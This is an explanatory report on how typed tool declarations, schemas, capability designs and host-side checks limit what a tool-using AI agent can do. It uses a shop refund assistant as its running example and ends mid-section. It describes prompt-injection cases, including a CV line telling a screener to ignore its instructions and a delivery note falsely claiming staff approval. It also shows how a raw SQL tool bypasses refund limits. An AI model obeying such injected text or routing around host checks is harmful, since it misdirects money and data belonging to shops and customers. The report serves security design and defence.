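# Typed interfaces as behavioural contracts for tool-using AI agents

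## What an agent's tool call is, and what a typed interface declares

A language model takes in text and generates more text, so on its own it cannot look up an order, send an email or move money. An AI agent connects the model in a loop to an ordinary program, called the host. The host gives the model a list of functions called tools, runs the calls the model generates and returns the results. Developers declare each tool much like a function in a language such as Java, with a name, parameters and a type for each one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a study of public code repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share of tools that take actions.

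In ordinary software, these declarations catch many mistakes. If a Java program passes a word where a function expects a number, the compiler rejects it before it runs. An agent differs from ordinary software because no programmer wrote out its calls in advance, and text that the model reads along the way can change which calls it makes. Whether typed declarations, and the errors that follow when a call breaks them, can still limit an agent depends on what a call is and what a declaration restricts.

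### The agent loop

When a customer tells an online shop's refund assistant that the lamp in order 1042 arrived broken, the host sends the model a single text containing the shop's instructions, the declarations of the available tools and the customer's message. The model generates a tool name, `get_order`, and an argument, `order_id` 1042, written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. This call is still only text and has not affected any order. The host checks that it names a real tool with acceptable arguments, runs its own code for `get_order` against the shop's database, and adds the resulting record to the end of the text. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. The model may now generate a call to a refund tool, which the host checks and carries out in the same way. The loop ends when the model generates ordinary prose for the customer instead of another call.

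According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own", and it receives only a tool's declaration and results, not the tool's code. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers act as the host. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. With that many calls, a person is unlikely to read each one before it runs, so the host's code has to do most of the checking.

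Results also return to the model as text. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* says a result should typically be a string, in whatever format the developer likes, which the model will then interpret. So the order record ends up in the same text as the shop's instructions.

### What the declarations contain

The refunds assistant has three tools. This report contrasts them with a fourth, `run_query`, which the assistant does not have unless stated otherwise.

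```
get_order(order_id: integer)

issue_refund(order_id: integer,
             amount_cents: integer from 1 to 5000,
             reason: damaged | not_delivered | wrong_item | duplicate_charge)

send_message(customer_id: integer, body: string)

run_query(sql: string)
```

`get_order` returns the customer's number, the items, the price, the delivery status and any delivery note typed at checkout. `issue_refund` pays out at most 5,000 cents (50 dollars) per call. `send_message` emails a customer. `run_query` passes a statement in SQL, the standard language for databases, straight to the shop's database.

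A *type* is a rule about which values may go in a given place. The type `integer` allows 1042 but not "the lamp order". The type `string` allows any text, while the type of `reason` allows only four particular words.

In the strict Java sense, a method's *signature* is its name plus the number and types of its parameters, according to Microsoft's *8.4.2 Method Signature*. For tools, a wider sense is more useful, which also includes the return type and the exceptions a method may raise. Oracle's *Chapter 8. Classes*, part of the Java language specification, treats both as further parts of a method's declaration. An *interface* is then the set of signatures through which a caller may use an object or a service. Oracle's *What Is an Interface?* compares it to the buttons on the front of a television set, which stand between the viewer and the wiring.

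A *contract* covers more than a signature, including what must hold before a call (the precondition), after it (the postcondition) and throughout (the invariant). MIT's *Specifications*, a set of course notes on programming, explains that whoever writes a method must meet its contract, and whoever calls the method can rely on it. For `issue_refund`, a sensible precondition is that the customer paid for the order and has not already been refunded, and a sensible postcondition is that the customer receives the stated amount exactly once. Neither appears in the signature above. This is easy to miss because the word "contract" is also used for signatures. Oracle calls a Java interface a contract that the compiler enforces, although the compiler enforces little beyond the method names and their types. Anthropic calls tool use as a whole a contract between the application and the model.

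An *exception* is a signal that a call could not complete normally, and a *handler* is whatever determines what happens next. Oracle's *Chapter 11. Exceptions* specifies that in Java, control jumps to the nearest enclosing handler for that kind of exception, and the code that caused the exception never resumes. An agent often has two handlers in a row. The host's code catches the exception and adds a sentence about the failure to the model's input. The model then generates a response, which may be an apology, a corrected call or an attempt to do the task another way.

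### Authority, and text that redirects the model

*Authority* is what a person or program has permission to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a classic tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives such grants and the unit of accountability in the system. In the refunds assistant, the customer has a claim only on her own orders and the model holds no credentials, but the host holds the shop's payment key, which can refund any order in the database.

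Surapani and colleagues point out that in agents generally, the user who makes the request, the component that picks the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different. This separation brings back an old security problem, the *confused deputy*, in which someone gets a program to use its authority for a purpose that person had no right to pursue.

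The usual way to confuse this deputy is *prompt injection*, in which text in the data a model reads redirects the model as if it were an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the shop, the delivery note on an order could be used in the same way. Somebody types into it that staff have approved the maximum refund, and the next time the model calls `get_order`, that sentence enters the running text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models inherently do not distinguish data from instructions. It considers that attempts to add the distinction through training or marking only overlay the concept on the model, and suggests treating the model as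 an "inherently confusable deputy".

SQL injection, an older attack in which a hostile user types database commands into a web form, shows why `get_order` and `run_query` differ so much even when they read the same table. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains the standard defence, the parameterised query. The programmer fixes the statement in advance and leaves a slot for a value, and the database cannot interpret whatever fills the slot as an instruction. The host can build `get_order` this way, with a slot for one integer. `run_query` has no such slot because the model writes the whole statement. Its single parameter has a type, but that type allows both a harmless lookup and a command to delete every order. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the documentation of a common standard for connecting tools to models, includes a similar sample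 tool, `execute_sql`, whose two parameters, a region and a query, are both plain strings.

### Three questions about one call

Suppose customer 311 is logged in and has two orders. Order 1042 is the lamp, which cost 2,400 cents and arrived broken. Order 1043 is a kettle, which cost 3,100 cents and works. She has asked for a refund on the lamp. The shop's rule is that customers may get refunds on their own orders, up to the price they paid. The correct call refunds 2,400 cents on order 1042 with the reason `damaged`. Here are three incorrect calls.

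| Arguments to `issue_refund` | Is it well formed? | Is this caller permitted to make it? | Is it the right call for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042, 7500, `damaged` | No: the amount is above 5,000 | | |
| 2077, 2400, `damaged` | Yes | No: order 2077 belongs to another customer | |
| 1043, 2400, `damaged` | Yes | Yes | No: she asked about the lamp, not the kettle |

The host needs more information to answer some of these questions than others. For the 7,500-cent call, it needs only the declaration. A few lines of code compare the argument with the declared range and reject the call, regardless of who made it or why.

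For order 2077 the declaration is useless, since 2077 is a perfectly good integer. The host has to establish who is asking, which is authentication, and then whether that person may do this, which is authorisation. Surapani and colleagues insist on keeping the two apart, because an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a specific request. They also argue that a model's choice of a tool should count as an input to the authorisation decision and never as the decision itself. Knowing an order's number settles nothing here. Model Context Protocol gives server developers the same advice about the identifiers that tools return for later use: on a server that authenticates its callers, such an identifier is only a name, so the server should check the caller's authorisation against it on every call. (Some object-oriented systems work differently, and there a reference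 to an object is itself the permission to use it.)

The refund on the kettle is the hard case because its arguments are valid, the customer owns the order, and the amount is below the price she paid. Only somebody who has read the conversation can tell that it is wrong. The model may have mixed up two orders without any attacker involved, although an injected delivery note could lead to the same call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes many security decisions of this sort as semantic rather than syntactic, and adds that users cannot specify in advance every permission an agent may need, because there are too many possible actions and they depend too much on context. Ordinary permission systems are also too coarse to make these decisions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, a typical permission in OAuth, the usual web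 standard for delegated access. It permits sending email but does not specify the task or the recipient.

One response is to have another model judge the call. *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, grades the choice of tool against the user's request as direct, prerequisite, supporting or misaligned, and judges the tool's input separately. This separation is useful in the kettle case, where the refund tool suits the customer's request and only the order number is wrong. If the system cannot parse the judging model's answer, it assumes the worst on both counts. But the judging model has to interpret meaning, so it can make mistakes that are not possible when comparing 7,500 with 5,000.

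The developer partly decides where the boundaries between the questions fall. The limit of 5,000 cents is a permission rule (perhaps no refunds above 50 dollars without a member of staff) that somebody chose to write as a type, which made it easy to enforce. OpenAI recommends going further and removing the `order_id` parameter if the application already has the order's number, for instance because the customer picked the order from a menu. The model then calls `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and code supplies the number. OpenAI presents this as a way to take work off the model, but it also restricts the model, which can no longer make the calls on orders 2077 and 1043, provided the code supplies the right number. The model can still call `submit_refund()` when the customer only wanted to know where her parcel was, because no parameter list can rule that out.

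### What has to pass through the interface

An interface restrains only the actions that must pass through it. Saltzer and Schroeder include this condition in their definition of a *protected subsystem*, a collection of procedures and data whose internals only its own procedures can access, and which outsiders may call only at designated entry points. The refund limit works if `issue_refund` is such an entry point and no other tool gives access to the money.

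If the assistant also has `run_query`, with a database account that has write access, the model can generate a statement that inserts a refund of 50,000 cents into the table of pending payments. The host still fully enforces the unchanged declaration of `issue_refund`, but that doesn't prevent the insert. Making the account read-only would prevent it, but the model could still read other customers' orders, bypassing any ownership check that the host applies in `get_order`.

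Deployed agents have similar gaps. Codex can run commands on the user's machine, inside a sandbox that limits which files and network connections those commands can reach. Bolin states that this sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools from other suppliers run outside it and have to enforce their own guardrails. A user who reads the sandbox's rules therefore learns only what that one tool can do, and the agent may be able to do much more.

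The model's final reply is also outside the typed interface, because it is prose that no signature covers. An assistant that can refund at most 50 dollars per call can still promise a customer 500 dollars.

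## How interface declarations limit callers in object-oriented programs

Designers of object-oriented languages have worked for decades to make callers go through an interface, because a large program is hard to get right when any part can change any other part's data. Their main tools are types, which restrict what a caller can do with an object, and visibility rules, which hide an object's internals.

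### A read-only view of an order

Suppose the shop's programmers work in Java and represent each order as an object, which bundles data with the methods that operate on it. A class is the code that defines one kind of object.

```
interface OrderView {
    int priceCents();
    String status();
}

class Order implements OrderView {
    private int price;
    public int priceCents()         { return price; }
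    public void setPrice(int cents) { price = cents; }
    ...
}
```

The code that produces monthly sales reports needs to read orders but not change them, so the programmers pass it each order in a variable `view` with the declared type `OrderView`. The variable holds a *reference*, through which the program reaches the object. The compiler uses only the declared type to decide which calls to allow, so it accepts `view.priceCents()` and rejects `view.setPrice(1)`, even though the object has a `setPrice` method. The keyword `private` hides the field `price` from code outside the class, so even code that can call every public method of an `Order` has to change the price through `setPrice`, where the programmers can put checks.

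However, the restriction belongs to the variable and not to the object, and one line gets around it:

```
((Order) view).setPrice(1);
```

This is a *downcast*, which makes Java treat a reference as having a more specific type. The compiler allows it because an `OrderView` might be an `Order`. At run time, Java checks the object's actual class, and the call proceeds because the object is an `Order`.

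Reflection is a feature that lets a program look up its own classes, fields and methods by name, and it goes further than a downcast. Mettler, Wagner and Close, in *Joe-E*, which presents a security-oriented subset of Java, point out that reflection can ignore the `private` keyword. The reporting code could then write to `price` directly and skip any checks in `setPrice`. (Current versions of Java let programmers close a module to this kind of access.)

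A separate object protects the order better than a narrow type does. The programmers can write a small class, `ReadOnlyOrder`, that keeps the real order in a private field and offers only the two reading methods. The downcast to `Order` now fails, because the object behind `view` is a `ReadOnlyOrder`. Code that uses reflection can still open the private field and reach the real order.

A model that can only generate tool calls cannot write a downcast, because it has no variables and the host's code determines what each call does. If one of its tools runs code that the model has written, the model can use downcasts in that code unless the language or the host blocks them.

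### What type soundness promises

A type system is *sound* if no program that passes the checker can produce the errors the system is supposed to rule out. In an object-oriented language, the typical error is a call to a method the object doesn't have. Proofs of soundness usually have two parts. *Preservation* means that if an expression has type T and the program runs one step of it, the result still has type T. *Progress* means that a well-typed program that has not finished either takes another step or stops with an error the language defines. Together they imply that the program never reaches a state for which the language has no rule.

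A program that passes the type checker can still produce many errors that the language defines, such as a failed downcast, a missing object or a division by zero. Java throws an exception for each. Real languages also have gaps in their type systems. Mettler and colleagues note that a Java collection declared as holding only strings may hold something else, so their library tests every element of an immutable array when the program creates the array.

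Soundness also does not guarantee that a method does what its name suggests. In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, Liskov and Wing give the example of a stack and a queue, which can both have a `put` method that adds an item and a `get` method that removes one. The types match exactly, so a type checker accepts either in place of the other. But a stack returns the item added last and a queue returns the item added first, so a program that needs one is unlikely to work with the other.

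### Contracts, and who is at fault

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, developed *design by contract* in the 1980s to cover what types leave out. It builds on a notation from logic, {P} m {Q}, which means that if P is true when method m starts, and m finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For the shop's refund method, the parts could be:

```
P:  the customer paid for the order,
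    1 ≤ amount ≤ 5000, and refunded + amount ≤ price
m:  refund(order, amount)
Q:  refunded afterwards = refunded before + amount
```

The lamp cost 2,400 cents, so a refund of 2,400 satisfies P the first time and raises `refunded` from 0 to 2,400. Repeating the call fails P because the total would be 4,800.

The contract also determines which code has to be fixed when a call fails. If P is false when the call arrives, the bug is in the caller, and the method isn't required to do anything, even return a sensible error. If P was true and Q turns out false, the bug is in the method. Whoever writes the class must also ensure that its invariant holds for every new order and whenever a public method returns. Here the invariant is that `refunded` never exceeds `price`.

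This division of blame works well among programmers who work together, because whoever made the mistake can correct it. It's much less useful against a hostile caller, who doesn't care about being blamed after taking the money. Mettler and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard called *defensive consistency*. An object may return a useless result to a client that breaks its preconditions, but it must keep its own invariants and continue to serve its other clients correctly.

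Their example is a purse in an online game, with a method that moves money in from another purse. Before it changes either balance, the method checks that the currencies match, that the amount is not negative, that the other purse holds enough, and that the sum will not overflow the number type. If any check fails, it throws an exception and no money moves. An injected delivery note may have influenced an agent's call, so the agent's host needs at least this much care and has to test the precondition P rather than assume it holds.

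### Replacing one refund service with another

A variable of type `RefundService` can hold an object of any subclass, including one written years later. A caller can therefore rely on the contract only if every subclass keeps to it. Liskov and Wing wrote in 1994 that this requires any property provable about objects of the parent type to hold for objects of the subtype too. Wayne, who writes about software correctness, gives a more practical version of the rule, which is that a subclass should pass all of its parent's black-box tests.

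Liskov and Wing break the requirement down into rules. The subtype's method must accept every argument type that the parent's method accepts, and its result must fit the parent's result type. It may not signal any exception that the parent's method does not list. The other rules are implications:

- Precondition: P(parent) ⇒ P(subtype), so the subtype may require less but not more.
- Postcondition: Q(subtype) ⇒ Q(parent), so the subtype may promise more but not less.
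- Invariant: I(subtype) ⇒ I(parent), for every legal state.
- History constraint: C(subtype) ⇒ C(parent), for every pair of an earlier and a later state.

A subtype may store its data differently from its parent, so the full versions of these rules also use a function that translates the subtype's values into the parent's. According to Azizi Search's encyclopaedia article *Liskov Substitution Principle*, the rules on preconditions and postconditions match those in Meyer's 1988 book. Liskov and Wing's main improvement was handling objects that a program can reach through more than one reference.

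Suppose `RefundService` has the contract above, lists `NotRefundable` as its only exception, and has the history constraint that an order's refunded total never falls. The shop then writes a subclass, `HolidayRefunds`, and considers five changes.

| Change in `HolidayRefunds` | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts up to 10,000 cents per call | Yes | The precondition is weaker |
| Refuses amounts below 500 cents | No | The precondition is stronger, so a valid call for 300 cents now fails |
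| Adds 200 cents of goodwill to each refund | No | The total rises by more than `amount`, which breaks the postcondition |
| Throws a new exception, `FraudHold` | No | Callers of the parent have no reason to expect it |
| Adds a method `reverse(order)` that cancels a refund | No | The refunded total can fall, which breaks the history constraint |

Calling `reverse` can affect code that knows only about `RefundService`. Another part of the program may hold the same object under the type `HolidayRefunds` and call `reverse` on it. The refunded total then drops from 2,400 to 0, which the parent's contract ruled out. Most earlier definitions of subtyping ignored extra methods because code that knows only the parent type can't call them. Liskov and Wing offer an alternative test, which requires the programmer to explain each new method as a combination of old ones. `reverse` fails this too, since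 no sequence of refunds lowers the total.

The 10,000-cent change is more worrying for security, because the rules allow it. A precondition limits what callers may request, and the parent's contract doesn't specify what the method does above 5,000 cents, so a subclass that pays those refunds still meets the contract. To bind every subclass, the shop has to move the limit into the postcondition by specifying that the method throws `NotRefundable` and pays nothing if the amount is above 5,000 cents. Liskov and Wing describe both styles for a `get` method on a collection. One version requires a non-empty collection, and the other accepts an empty collection and signals an exception.

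They note that a compiler could check the rules on signatures and exceptions. The other rules need proof or testing. Java's compiler doesn't catch every new exception, though, because programmers don't have to declare unchecked ones. The rules cover only safety properties, meaning that nothing bad happens, so they don't guarantee that the customer's money eventually arrives.

### Why a name should carry its own permission

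A precondition on refunds could require that the customer owns the order, but programmers would have to remember to add the same check to every method that takes an order number. The confused deputy problem, which the previous section introduced in the form of prompt injection, comes from a case where the check was hard even to formulate.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive debugging output. According to Agent Communications Vault's summary of Hardy's note, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so the company had given it permission to write any file in that directory. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. When a user gave BILL as the name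 of the debugging file, the compiler's permission allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but somebody may have a legitimate use for that directory, and it may not have existed when the programmers wrote the compiler. It could refuse to write to BILL, but BILL may not be the only sensitive file there, and controlling access is not a compiler's job. Hardy attributes the problem to the fact that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the special permission. The file name is passed as plain text, which doesn't indicate which authority should apply.

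Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on secure programming languages, illustrates the alternative with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two file names, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's command shell opens both files first and passes on two *file descriptors*, which are direct connections to those files. `cat` needs no other access to the file system, although ordinary Unix gives it the user's full access anyway. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of course slides, applies the same fix to the compiler. A separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher isn't allowed to write to BILL, opening the file fails before the compiler is involved.

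An order number in a tool call works like a file name given to `cp`, because the host can act on whichever order the number identifies. The host could instead give the model something like the file descriptors that `cat` uses, which are positions in a table that the operating system keeps for each running program. When customer 311 logs in, the host would fetch her two orders, keep them in a list for that conversation, and let the model pick item 1 or item 2. Another customer's order number, such as 2077, would then refer to nothing. The model could still confuse the kettle with the lamp, since both would be on the list.

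### References as permissions

An *object-capability* language extends the `cat` style to every object in a program. In Miller's definition, a reference identifies an object, gives permission to use it, and provides the means of using it, and these three functions cannot be separated. A *capability* is a reference to anything other than plain data. Plain data, such as the number 1042, is available to anyone who can guess it.

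Code can get a reference to an object in only four ways. It had the reference when the program started, it created the object itself, its own creator supplied the reference, or another object with access to both the code and the referenced object passed the reference in a call. A reviewer can therefore map which objects refer to which others and work out an upper bound on what any piece of code could ever reach.

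In such a language, the shop could create an object for the lamp request. The object would hold private references to the refund service and to order 1042, with one method, `refund(reason)`, which pays 2,400 cents. Code that has only this object cannot refund the kettle or order 2077, because it has no reference to either and no parameter for naming one. OpenAI's advice to remove `order_id` from the tool has a similar effect. Duffy (2015), in *Objects as Secure Capabilities*, describes the same approach in Midori, an experimental Microsoft operating system, and notes that programmers can make capabilities as fine or as coarse as they like.

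Wrappers can also revoke access. Miller describes the *caretaker*, an object that forwards calls to another object while a switch is on. Whoever created the caretaker keeps the switch, so the shop could cut off refunds when a conversation ends. Revocation fails if the wrapped object exposes a direct reference to itself. A stronger version, the *membrane*, avoids this by wrapping every reference that passes through it in either direction.

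But a list of the references that code holds doesn't show everything the code can cause. Miller distinguishes *permission*, which covers the objects that code can call directly, from *authority*, which covers every effect it can cause. If Bob cannot open the password file, but Alice writes into it whatever Bob sends her, Bob has the authority to change the file without the permission. Similarly, a stranger who types a delivery note has no permission on any order, but has some authority over refunds if the model tends to follow instructions in the notes it reads.

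Plain Java does not qualify as an object-capability language. Miller excludes it because objects can affect each other through changeable global variables, without holding references to each other. Mettler and colleagues point out that the standard library also lets any code use a file by passing its name to `new File(...)`, unless the operating system or a separate permission check stops it. They call this *ambient* authority, because code has it without being given it.

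A method's signature restricts the code behind it much more in a language without ambient authority. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a graphics program that downloads plug-ins for new image formats. Each plug-in has a method `decode`, which takes an array of bytes and returns a picture. In ordinary Java, a plug-in with that signature can still read files and send them over the network. In Joe-E, a plug-in can affect only what it receives, and it receives only bytes. The worst that a malicious plug-in can do to the rest of the program is return the wrong picture. Mettler and colleagues conclude that a method's signature can serve as a security policy. This policy restricts the code behind the interface, whereas the earlier examples restricted the caller. More recent researchers have also used Scala's types to track capabilities.

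Exceptions can undermine such a policy. Suppose Bob passes a secret capability to a helper, and the helper throws an exception that contains it. If Bob does not catch the exception, it reaches Bob's caller, which can extract the capability with a downcast. Joe-E prevents this by requiring every exception to be immutable, so exceptions cannot store capabilities.

These claims about wrappers can be proved formally. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer developed a logic for verifying that a wrapper protects its private state from unknown and untrusted code.

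### Java's record as a security boundary

For many years, browsers ran small Java programs called applets from websites that the user had no reason to trust. Java kept applets in a sandbox, and a component called the Security Manager did much of the enforcement. When code tried to do something sensitive, such as opening a file, the Security Manager checked the chain of methods that had led to the request and threw an exception unless every class in the chain had permission. Trusted library code could end this check early, so that its callers didn't need the permission themselves.

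The Java sandbox relied on types and visibility rules to protect itself. Java kept the active Security Manager in a private field, and an attacker who could set that field to null switched off all the checks. Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, describes Java as the number one attack vector for cyber criminals in 2013 and 2014.

For *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 publicly available exploits. They ran each one, discarded those that did not work, cut the rest down to the essential code and merged duplicates. This left 61, of which 56 escaped the sandbox completely. They then counted how many exploits used each of nine weaknesses, and found that most used several.

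| Weakness | What the attacker does | Exploits (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes | Uses internal library classes that are off limits | 32 |
| Class loading | Obtains a forbidden class | 31 |
| Privileged classes | Adds a new class with full permissions | 31 |
| Reflection | Reaches hidden fields and methods | 28 |
| Confused deputies | Gets a trusted class to make a call | 22 |
| Caller-sensitive methods | Exploits checks that look only at the immediate caller | 22 |
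| Method handles | Uses a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Serialization and type confusion | Rebuilds objects from crafted data, or passes off one type as another | 9 |
| Privileged execution | Runs code that passes every permission check | 7 |

Only four of the 61 exploits involved type confusion, in which Java treats an object of one type as another, so the type system's core guarantee mostly held. The larger problem was the surrounding library, which contained many trusted methods, some of which attackers could misuse.

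Nine of the exploits relied on the same kind of mistake. A trusted class had a method that accepted any other method `m` and ran `m.invoke(this, args)`. Java ignores the first argument when `m` is a static method, meaning one that belongs to a class and not to any particular object. An attacker could therefore pass in any static method in the library and have the trusted class call it, even though the line appears to call methods only on `this`, the trusted class's own object. Some sensitive methods skipped their permission check when the immediate caller was trusted, so these calls succeeded, much as Hardy's compiler used its own permissions on a file name supplied by a user.

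The sample shows that many independent routes led out of the sandbox, and that closing one often left a similar one open. Holzinger and colleagues found that vendors' patches often fixed the specific hole but not the underlying problem. The counts do not measure how often criminals used each weakness. The sample contains only published exploits, 52 of the original 87 came from a single security research company, and every attack the sandbox stopped is left out.

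Java's maintainers have since abandoned the Security Manager. In Java 17, they marked it for removal, as OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) proposed. Inside Java's *JEP targeted to JDK 24* (November 2024) announced that version 24 would permanently disable it. In that version, a program that tries to turn it on gets an error.

In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley justify this step mainly on the grounds that the permission scheme was little used and hard to maintain. It was so complex that Java always left it off by default, and very few applications turned it on. In the maintainers' experience, most of those that did granted every permission to their own code. Meanwhile, more than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions, more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, and the maintainers had to review every change to any of them. Mullan and Buckley add that most current threats involve malicious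 data, which the Security Manager was poorly equipped to stop. They recommend restricting Java programs from outside, with containers or operating system controls.

Disabling the Security Manager removed Java's permission checks but left its type system unchanged. Malicious data matters particularly for agents, because a delivery note containing injected instructions is data. The refund code would still pass a check for trustworthiness, because it is the shop's own.

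### Would a safer subset have held?

Supporters of capability languages can reply that this record is little evidence about their approach, because Java's other features kept undermining its permission checks. Joe-E is a subset of Java that removes those features. A verifier first checks the source code and rejects anything outside the subset. Programmers cannot define methods in native code, which can bypass Java's rules altogether. Global variables may hold only immutable data. Programs may use only an approved part of the standard library, which excludes the form of reflection that bypasses `private`.

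Holzinger and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson. They observe that Java's protection of restricted classes was capability-based, in that any code that obtained one could use it without further checks. More than half of the exploits took advantage of this. The researchers would ideally replace this design with proper permission checks on each use.

The capability side has the stronger argument about Java itself. The exploits obtained restricted classes mostly through confused deputies, reflection and loading by name, and an object-capability language removes or tightly restricts those routes. But Holzinger and colleagues are right that a design with no later check fails completely once a reference leaks, so a Joe-E program is safe only if nothing in its approved library leaks one.

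People have to put that library together by hand, a process Mettler and colleagues call *taming*. They had to leave out `getParentFile()`, because code with access to one file could use it to reach the root of the file system. They also had to block a constructor that normally opens a file inside a given directory, because it can open any file if the directory is null. When reviewers examined the approved list for E, an earlier capability language, they found several unsafe methods. Mettler and colleagues admit that they may have made similar mistakes, and call taming a substantial weakness of their approach.

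The practical evidence for Joe-E is also fairly limited. Its designers used it for an HTML parser and for Waterken, a web server with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java that reviewers still have to trust. Neither program is likely to have faced attacks comparable to those on Java in browsers.

Taming an agent's few narrow tools should be easier than taming the Java library. A reviewer can read the code behind `get_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_message` and check what each one lets the model reach. `run_query` would fail that review for the same reason as `new File(...)`, because both turn a string into access to whatever the string names.

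## How a method signature becomes a tool schema and a checked call

Before a Java program runs, the compiler rejects any call that doesn't match the method's signature. With a tool, the developer writes the signature as data, the model provider adds it to the model's input, the model generates a call, and the host decides whether to run it. The limit of 5,000 cents on `issue_refund` can be enforced at one of these steps and only a suggestion at another.

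### Writing the signature as data

Developers usually write tool signatures in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing which JSON values are acceptable. In the format of the Model Context Protocol, the refund tool looks like this:

```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order the customer has paid for.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id":     {"type": "integer"},
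      "amount_cents": {"type": "integer",
                       "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000},
      "reason":       {"type": "string",
                       "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered",
                                "wrong_item", "duplicate_charge"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The last two lines of the schema add checks that Java makes automatically. Java rejects a call with a missing or extra argument, but JSON Schema treats every property as optional unless `required` lists it, and accepts unlisted properties unless `additionalProperties` is false. Without the last line, a call could include `"approved_by_staff": true`, and the check would let it through to the refund code. The Model Context Protocol recommends setting `additionalProperties` to false even for tools without parameters, because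 a bare `{"type": "object"}` accepts any object.

This translation loses part of the contract. The protocol's tool declarations have no field for exceptions, so the host cannot determine from them how a tool may fail. The precondition that the customer has paid can go only into the description, as prose for the model to read. The schema can include rules that connect two parameters. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the version of 28 July 2026 allows every keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, including if-then rules, so the shop could cap refunds for `not_delivered` at 2,000 cents. But a schema can check only the arguments of a single call, so it can't compare a refund with what the customer paid.

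A schema may also refer to another schema at a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids implementations from fetching these schemas automatically. If an unresolved reference makes a schema impossible to check, implementations should reject the schema instead of treating it as permissive.

Once the declaration exists, the 5,000-cent limit can take effect in several places:

| Where the limit applies | Who is responsible | What happens to an amount of 7,500 |
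|---|---|---|
| Schema in the model's input | Model provider | It becomes less likely |
| Blocking of invalid tokens during generation | Model provider | It can't occur, if the provider supports number ranges |
| Validator | Host | The host rejects the call |
| Code behind the tool | Whoever runs the tool | It depends on what the code checks |

### A schema in the prompt is only a request

OpenAI inserts tool declarations into the system message, the instructions at the start of the model's input, in a syntax the model was trained on. A limit such as `"maximum": 5000` therefore reaches the model as text, which makes a larger amount less likely but does not prevent one.

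Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a booking tool that takes the number of passengers as an integer. Without further enforcement, the model might generate a string instead, such as the word "two" or the digit 2 in quotation marks. Early models often made such mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that gpt-4-0613, a model from 2023, scored below 40% on a test of following complex schemas. A 2024 model scored 100% with its output constrained to the schema. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complex schemas better, so the constraint does not account for the whole difference.

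### Blocking invalid tokens

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one. *Constrained decoding* changes these probabilities before the program picks a token. Providers offer it for tools as a "strict" setting.

The provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what text may come next. At each step, it finds the set A of tokens that could still lead to a call matching the schema. It then sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

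p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A), if t is in A
p′(t) = 0, if t is not in A

Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp because she has changed her mind, and the model has written a refund call as far as the opening quotation mark of `reason`. The example below uses invented probabilities and represents each allowed word by its first token alone.

| Next token | Probability before | Allowed? | Probability after |
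|---|---|---|---|
| `changed` | 0.70 | No | 0 |
| `wrong` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.50 |
| `damaged` | 0.09 | Yes | 0.30 |
| `not` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.17 |
| `duplicate` | 0.01 | Yes | 0.03 |

If the program picks `wrong`, the grammar then allows only the rest of `wrong_item` and a closing quotation mark. The finished call matches the schema but gives a false reason, which is harder to catch than a malformed call. Without constrained decoding, the model would probably have generated something like `changed_mind`, which the host could easily have rejected.

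OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns of this effect. The model always tries to fit the schema, so it may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. The shop could add a fifth reason, `other`, and have the host send calls with that reason to a member of staff. The model could also decline to call the tool. The documentation for mistral.rs, an open-source program that runs models, explains in *Strict tool calling* that strict mode constrains the arguments of a call but doesn't force the model to make one.

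### What strict modes enforce in late 2026

No major provider enforces all of JSON Schema during generation. OpenAI and Anthropic both enforce basic types, required fields and lists of fixed choices. They differ on number ranges, which matter more for refunds. The following table combines the two companies' documentation with a comparison by dottxt, which itself offers structured output. The column for Google's Gemini models comes from that comparison and may not hold for every tool call, because the comparison covers structured output in general.

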